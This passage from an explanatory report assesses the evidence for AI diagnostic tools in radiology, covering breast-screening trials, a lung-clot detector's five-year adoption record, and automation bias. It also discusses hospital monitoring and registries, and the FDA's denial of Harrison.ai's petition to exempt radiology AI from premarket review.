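| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | One radiologist and the AI | +4% (0% to 9%) |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist | One radiologist with AI support | +13.8% (not given) |

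The meta-analysis pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found an increase of 13% (confidence interval −17% to 55%). It advises against using that number because the trials addressed different questions. Buyers should look for the study whose reading arrangement matches their own. For a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, AI-STREAM is the closest match, although MASAI has the better design.

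A larger randomised trial, EDITH, has begun in the United Kingdom. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. With more sites and more women than MASAI, it should answer some of the questions that MASAI left open. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't fix the immediate shortage of radiologists.

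AI can also select women for MRI. UA.News' *Sweden* (2026) reports on a trial from the Karolinska Institute in which software reviewed the mammograms of 59,810 women with negative results and rated 4,555 of them as high risk. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to either be offered MRI or receive standard screening. Over 27 months, 26 per 1,000 women in the standard group had a delayed diagnosis, compared with 5 per 1,000 in the MRI group. The researchers counted a diagnosis as delayed if it was an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

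The reduction in delayed diagnoses was large, with about 48 offers of MRI for each one avoided. But the estimate is based on few cases, roughly 17 women against 3 if the groups were equal in size. The score separated the women well by risk, since fewer than 3 per 1,000 in the low-risk group had a delayed diagnosis. The software is a research tool not authorised for clinical use, and the trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

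### Evidence outside breast screening

Outside mammography, large studies often lack the comparison needed to show a benefit. For example, Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports on a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital system, that tested an aneurysm detector from the Israeli company Aidoc on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries. According to the article's title, AI helps radiologists detect more aneurysms, but the radiologists in the study never saw the AI's output. The researchers compared it with the radiologists' readings afterwards.

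The AI had 84.6% sensitivity and the radiologists 71.8%. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the AI. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, an increase of 39%. These figures fit the following counts:

| | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| Aneurysm found by both | 110 |
| Aneurysm found only by the AI | 55 |
| Aneurysm found only by the radiologist | 30 |
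| False alarm by the AI | 46 |
| False alarm by the radiologist | 11 |

The first three rows add up to 195, and using 195 as the total number of aneurysms gives both reported sensitivities. So the total apparently leaves out aneurysms that both missed, which makes both sensitivities too high.

A radiologist who saw the AI's flags might have found up to 55 more aneurysms and raised up to 46 more false alarms, depending on which flags they believed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, residents ordered follow-up scans for many false aneurysm marks, while neuroradiologists mostly ignored them. The Northwell study shows that the AI could help radiologists find more aneurysms, but not how much of that benefit patients would receive.

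Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes a chest X-ray study presented at a European cancer congress that year. AI software analysed 494,688 X-rays from 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists checked the flagged images and sent 4,288 patients for further tests, which confirmed 209 lung cancers. Another 245 suspicious findings were still under investigation.

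That is about 20 work-ups per confirmed cancer so far. Of the 189 patients with a known age, 45.5% were under 55 or at least 75, outside the usual range for lung cancer screening. The software could reach people whom a screening programme would not invite. However, 56% of the cancers with a known stage had already spread to distant organs.

Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, calls the 209 cancers "previously undiagnosed", but this doesn't mean that radiologists would have missed them, because any new cancer is undiagnosed until someone reads the image. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many diagnoses the AI added.

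Governments don't always wait for such evidence. England plans to extend AI for chest X-rays from half of its hospital trusts to all of them by 2029, at a cost of £20 million. The government's announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology proven and cites early data in which radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". An average for all scans should be shorter than the time for the most complex ones, with or without AI. The figure also doesn't measure whether the diagnoses were right.

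The evidence is better for AI-assisted colonoscopy, which gastroenterologists rather than radiologists perform. The AI marks possible growths on live video while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1% with AI. Most of the gain in the smaller trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer, which leaves much the same uncertainty as with the additional cancers found in breast screening.

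### What one hospital can test

A single hospital can't repeat MASAI, because it would need about 45,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing a rise in detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000. At 20,000 women screened a year, that would take four and a half years. Even in MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women, the increase in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

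Reading time is much easier to test than cancer outcomes because every examination provides a measurement. If reading times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about 2,300 examinations in each group are enough to detect a difference of 5 seconds. A hospital could run that test in a few months and join a larger trial or registry to study cancer outcomes.

To avoid the problems in PRAIM, the hospital's software should randomly assign each examination to reading with or without the tool before any radiologist sees a tag or score. The analysis should then count each examination in its assigned group, even if a radiologist switches viewers. For a tool that alerts a whole team, such as a stroke detector, switching it on and off between patients may be impractical. Hospitals can instead introduce the tool at different sites in a random order, as in a trial at four stroke centres that Sánchez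 cites. Each site provides data from before and after the change, and comparison with sites still waiting shows whether results would have improved without the tool.

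## Monitoring, regulation and liability after installation

A trial tests a tool with one set of scanners, patients and readers, and all of these change after a hospital adopts it. The CT department may introduce a new protocol, the hospital may take over a clinic with older patients, or the supplier may release a new version. Any of these changes can make the tool less accurate. The radiologist may not notice, because a scan with a missed clot gets the same grey indicator as a healthy one, so the hospital needs records to detect the loss of accuracy.

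### What a hospital should record

In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) describes a local acceptance test that some institutions run in three phases over three to six months. Staff first run the tool on cases with known diagnoses, separately from patient care. If it performs as expected, they try it on a limited scale with everyday patients. If accuracy and user experience are both good, the hospital releases it fully and keeps monitoring it.

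Sanayei and colleagues' test in Ontario is an example of the first phase. It found that the tool's sensitivity was 75% instead of the advertised 96%. Such a test also gives the hospital a baseline. Without one, staff who find poor results in the second year can't tell whether the tool got worse or never worked well on their patients.

After installation, the useful records are these:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
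|---|---|
| The tool's output and the final report for every examination | A rise in disagreement, in either direction |
| Later diagnoses from biopsies, repeat scans and return visits | Errors that the tool and the radiologist shared |
| Software version, threshold, scanner and scan protocol | Which change came just before a shift in results |
| Age, sex, and whether the patient came from the emergency department, a ward or a clinic | Errors concentrated in one group |
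| Scans that the tool failed to process or processed late | Patients whom the tool never checked |

If a tool fails to run on a scan, a radiologist who sees no alert may assume that the tool found nothing. In the lung-clot study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had the tool's result for only 86% of the scans taken after installation.

The American College of Radiology wants hospitals to retest a tool after a software update, a change of scanner or protocol, or a shift in the patient population, such as when the hospital acquires a new site. Missed performance targets and slow or missing results should also trigger a review. If the tool has deteriorated, the hospital can notify the supplier, audit a sample of cases and suspend the tool, then monitor it before restoring full use.

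A hospital can detect some problems quickly by tracking how often its radiologists disagree with the AI. At the rates in the lung-clot study, a hospital with 500 of these scans a month would get about 53 flags, and its radiologists would reject 16% of them. If a new scanner caused more false alarms and the rejection rate rose to 26%, the hospital would need about 120 flags, or a little over two months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An increase in clots missed by the AI is harder to detect, because the records show a miss only if the radiologist finds the clot.

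### Five years with the clot detector

The lung-clot study is the most detailed published example of such records. Its 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists cover the period from 2012 to 2024, including the years before installation. The agreement figures come from 53,880 later scans, signed by 169 radiologists, for which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had both the tool's result and the radiologist's diagnosis. For every 10,000 of those scans, the results were:

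| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged a clot | 892 | 174 |
| Tool flagged nothing | 157 | 8,777 |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the flags and 98% of the negative results. Agreement on negative results is 97% if every radiologist counts equally, regardless of how many scans they read.

The tool rarely helped with triage because, for the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. It worked mostly as a second check. For patients with a clot, the average time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. The researchers consider this consistent with a longer review of flagged findings. But this time includes the wait for the scanner, and the share of scans from emergency patients rose from 56% to 75% after installation, so the increase may have little to do with reading time.

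The number of scans per radiologist per month also nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The researchers suggest that the tool may have improved workflow, but they mention changes in staffing and the number of scans too. Fewer radiologists signed these reports after installation (187, compared with 309 over the longer earlier period), which would raise the average even if no one worked faster.

### Learning or automation bias?

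In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the tool's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Their disagreement with negative results stayed at 2% to 3% throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned to trust a tool that was usually right. It could also mean that they stopped checking. The example below uses invented numbers to show that both explanations fit the same rejection rates:

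| Per 100 flags | If radiologists learned | If they developed automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the flags were | 90 clots, 10 false alarms | 74 clots, 26 false alarms |
| Rejected in the first year | 20 clots, 10 false alarms | 4 clots, 26 false alarms |
| Rejected in the second year | 3 clots, 9 false alarms | 2 clots, 10 false alarms |
| Radiologists' errors in the first year | 20 | 4 |
| Radiologists' errors in the second year | 4 | 18 |

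In both columns, radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. If they learned, 17 more patients per 100 flags get treatment for a real clot. If they developed automation bias, 16 patients per 100 flags take blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding, for a clot they don't have.

Three kinds of data would separate the explanations:

- **Confirmed diagnoses.** Experts who can't see the tool's output could reread 100 flagged scans on which the radiologist reported a clot in the second year. In the example, they would find about 1 false alarm if radiologists had learned and 18 if they had developed automation bias.
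- **Planted errors.** The hospital could insert old scans with a known false flag. By the second year, radiologists would accept 10% of them in the first case and 62% in the second.
- **Periods without the tool.** The hospital could hide the output for randomly chosen scans. The difference in diagnoses would show how many depend on the tool, but experts would still have to establish whether those diagnoses were right.

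Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' only measure of whether a patient had a clot was the radiologist's report, which the radiologist usually completed with the tool's result available. They leave open whether the fall reflects learning or automation bias, and add that radiologists may have agreed with the tool more often to reduce their legal risk.

The tool itself may also have changed. If it kept flagging about 11% of scans and radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags, they should have diagnosed about 2 more clots per 100 scans, unless they reported fewer in the scans it didn't flag. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, but it moved between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of 2 points could have gone unnoticed. Alternatively, the tool may have raised fewer false alarms after the first year, leaving radiologists less to reject. The supplier updated the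 interface during the study, though the researchers describe the core functions as consistent. The yearly figures also seem to be simple averages across sites, so a few small hospitals could account for much of the fall.

### Differences between radiologists

An average rejection rate hides large differences between radiologists. The 5% who disagreed most with the AI rejected at least 65% of its flags in the first year, 30% in the third and about 50% in the fifth. The median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero.

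Most radiologists saw too few flags for a rejection rate of zero to be good evidence of blind acceptance. At the median of about five scans a month, a radiologist gets about seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags in the long run would still reject none in about four years out of ten. Small numbers can also produce misleadingly high rates, since a radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rate of 50%. The researchers suggest that the later rise among the most sceptical radiologists might reflect a return to independent judgement, but chance could explain some of it.

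Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). This was one of many comparisons, and nobody checked which group was right more often. Neither years of experience nor time of day made a clear difference.

The software also logged how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see the key image. The quarter of radiologists who did so least often (8% of alerts) and the quarter who did so most often (45%) both agreed with 81% of flags. A group in between, who did so for 26% of alerts, agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the second examined the tool's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. They did not test this explanation, but it illustrates why a hospital shouldn't rate its radiologists by how often they agree with the tool. Two radiologists with the same agreement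 rate can use the tool very differently, and either may be the better reader.

### Follow-up scans and deaths

Repeat scans are an easy source of later diagnoses. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan was read with the tool, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The table shows what happened to those in this group whose scans the tool and the radiologist had disagreed about. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 48 and 26 patients.

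| First scan | Second scan: neither found a clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the tool found a clot | 65% | 31% | 4% |

The 54% is weak evidence that radiologists were often wrong when they reported a clot that the tool had not found. Blood thinners are meant to resolve clots within weeks or months, so a second scan can be clear even if the first diagnosis was right. Even among patients in whom both the tool and the radiologist had found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

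The 31% in the second row is more worrying. It represents about eight patients whose radiologist rejected a flag and whose second scan, within a month, showed a clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of these clots may have formed after the first scan. A hospital could resolve most of these cases by having a specialist reread the first scans, which would take about an afternoon for eight patients. The other 96% of patients had no second scan within 30 days, so this method leaves most disagreements unresolved.

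The paper's abstract reports no change in deaths, but its own table is less reassuring:

| Patients who died within | Before installation | After installation | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.34% | 5.13% | +0.79 points (0.15) |
| 90 days | 7.05% | 7.73% | +0.67 points (0.18) |
| 1 year | 11.71% | 11.84% | +0.14 points (0.22) |

The increases in deaths at 30 and 90 days are too large to be due to chance, with about 8 more deaths per 1,000 patients in the first month. But the tool may not have caused them. The period after installation included the COVID-19 pandemic, and far more of the scans came from emergency departments. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from these changes.

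The same comparison couldn't have shown a realistic benefit either. According to figures the paper cites, more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. If the tool had led radiologists to find one more clot in every 100 patients, which would be a large improvement, it would have prevented about 0.2 deaths per 100 patients, less than the 0.3-point margin of error at 30 days. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the sites' different installation dates to estimate the tool's effects on diagnoses and deaths. That would remove changes that affected all the sites at once, including much of the pandemic's effect, but a benefit of this size might still be too small to detect.

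### What a national registry can and cannot detect

A single hospital can't tell whether its rejection rate is unusual. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets hospitals compare their results. Software at each site collects the tool's output and version, the final radiology report, and technical data about the scan, such as equipment settings. The software removes anything that identifies the patient before sending the data to the registry, and it does not send the images.

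If radiologists at one hospital reject 30% of a tool's flags while those at other hospitals with the same product reject 10%, staff can look for a local cause, such as an unusual scan protocol. The American College of Radiology reports that hospitals can also use the registry to check a tool's performance in subgroups of patients and spot a gradual decline.

The main weakness is that the registry treats the final report as the correct diagnosis. If the radiologist follows the tool's error, the registry records agreement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the tool flags 85 of them, and radiologists confirm all 85. The tool's sensitivity is 85%, but the registry's figure depends on how many of the other 15 the radiologists find:

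| Clots found by radiologists after the tool missed them | Clots missed by both | Tool's sensitivity according to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 85% |
| 10 | 5 | 89% |
| 5 | 10 | 94% |
| 0 | 15 | 100% |

When radiologists check the tool's output less carefully, they agree with it more often, so the tool appears to improve. A hospital that monitored only agreement would therefore record its best figures when its patients were at most risk.

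The American College of Radiology recommends that experts review cases in which the tool and the report disagree. This would correct some errors in reports, but it would miss every clot that both the tool and the report missed. Experts also need to reread a random sample of scans on which both found nothing. If both had missed 10 clots, rereading 300 of those scans would find about three of them. The College plans to connect the registry to patients' medical records, which would add some later diagnoses. It also acknowledges that radiologists can't easily check some outputs, such as a score for future risk.

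The American College of Radiology's other programme, ARCH-AI, recognises practices that follow its recommendations for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. The programme does not yet offer accreditation, but the college planned to submit a draft practice standard to its council in spring 2026 as a basis for doing so (American College of Radiology, 2026). Recognition is evidence that a practice has procedures for catching errors, but not that they work.

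Monitoring also costs money. The American College of Radiology notes that insurers don't specifically pay US practices to test or monitor AI, and that small practices often have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. These practices depend most on checks that others do before a tool reaches them.

### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to drop one of those checks for some radiology software. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* lists four types: software that detects suspicious spots, software that characterises them, software that does both, and triage software. Under the proposal, a company that already had clearance for one such product could have sold others without a new 510(k) application. A new triage tool would have required an earlier clearance for triage, while clearance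 for any one of the other three types would have been enough for new products of all three.

In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, let hospitals export the results, and sell only to sites that trained their users. Users would also have needed the qualifications to read the images without the tool.

Harrison.ai mainly argued that the US procedure keeps useful tools from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website, the company describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. The company's nine US clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT. It argues that reader studies are slow and expensive, that the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that rural patients wait longest for a reading. The company would have profited from the exemption, but the difference between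 100 findings and 13 is large enough to take its complaint seriously. A longer list of findings is an advantage only if the tool is accurate on each, and the dispute was about who should check that accuracy.

RSNA opposed the exemption outright in February 2026. It argued that a company's success with one product is little evidence that its next will work, since a company whose software finds tumours on mammograms may not be able to build software that finds nodules on CT. It also pointed out that radiology software can fail unnoticed by missing a finding, and that the systems for detecting such failures after sale are still weak. RSNA instead wants both suppliers and users to report problems directly to the FDA.

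The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) focused on the legal test for an exemption. One condition is that either users can readily detect changes that make a device less safe before the device causes harm, or such changes don't materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. The center argued that nobody can see such a change by looking at software, and that routine testing might reveal it only after many patients had been harmed.

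The American College of Radiology took a middle position and listed conditions under which an exemption might be acceptable. These included a public summary of each product's performance, a prior clearance for the same type of device, and mandatory participation in an independent registry such as its own. It also explained that the FDA's existing complaint database misses most AI errors because radiologists who disagree with a tool write their report and move on to the next patient, and rarely file a complaint.

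In experiments on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues, a tool's wrong output misled even experienced, qualified readers. Tests of the tool alone would not have revealed this. The finding fits poorly with the College's suggestion that, if only physicians qualified to read without the tool may use it, studies of how readers perform with it may matter less and tests of the tool alone could replace them.

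The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency gave several reasons:

- A company's earlier clearance doesn't show that it can test a different product properly.
- Detecting a spot and judging whether it is cancer require different tests.
- The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.
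- Radiologists often can't tell that a tool is wrong in time to prevent harm. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, they may need a biopsy to find out.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency also considered itself legally unable to grant the exemption.

The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance. The agency took this as evidence that experienced companies still need review, while Harrison.ai took it as evidence that the requirements are unreasonable. A hold means that the FDA wants more information, so the holds don't show how many of the products would have harmed patients and can't settle the argument. They do undermine the petition's assumption that a company learns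 from one clearance how to meet the standard for the next.

As an alternative, the FDA pointed to predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes updates in advance and can then release them without a new application. RSNA wants these plans to be compulsory and wants hospitals to receive a detailed history of every change. Hospitals have another reason to record the software version with each result under these plans, because a tool may change after they have tested it.

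The denial of the petition kept premarket review in place, but it also kept the petition's monitoring, export and training conditions from taking effect. Hospitals that want these conditions have to negotiate them in their contracts.

### Oversight duties and the incentive to agree

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the person using the tool. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. When they do, a hospital could satisfy much of the wording by naming a radiologist and providing a course. However, general warnings made no significant difference in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment.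 Counting how many planted errors the radiologist catches would better show whether the oversight works.

Radiologists are also less likely to use their right to overrule a tool if they fear the consequences. Suppose a tool marks a spot that a radiologist thinks has a 2% chance of being an aneurysm. If the radiologist dismisses the mark and the aneurysm later bursts, the family's lawyer can point to a record showing that the software marked it. If the radiologist orders an unnecessary MRI, the patient loses a morning and someone pays for the scan, but a lawsuit is much less likely. Agreeing with the tool is therefore legally safer for the radiologist, even if they are almost sure that it is wrong. Kim and colleagues and Bernstein and colleagues both found signs of this in their experiments.

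When the tool marks nothing, the legal incentive is weaker but still unhelpful. A radiologist takes little legal risk by reporting a cancer that the tool missed. But if the radiologist misses it too, the record contains no disagreement between them, so the tool's result adds no legal reason to search more carefully. Fear of lawsuits may therefore make radiologists more cautious about the tool's false alarms without making them better at catching the cancers it misses.

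US regulation doesn't settle how courts should treat a radiologist who disagreed with a tool. The American College of Radiology noted that the proposed exemption would not have directly changed liability law, but that changing a device's regulatory status could influence what courts or institutions regard as proper care.

A radiologist's reasonable decision to override the AI is easier to defend if the hospital keeps verified figures on the AI's accuracy there. If experts have confirmed that 16 of every 100 flags at that hospital are false alarms, a radiologist who rejects a flag and records why is doing what the hospital expects. The same figures would help the hospital decide whether a falling rejection rate reflects fewer false alarms.
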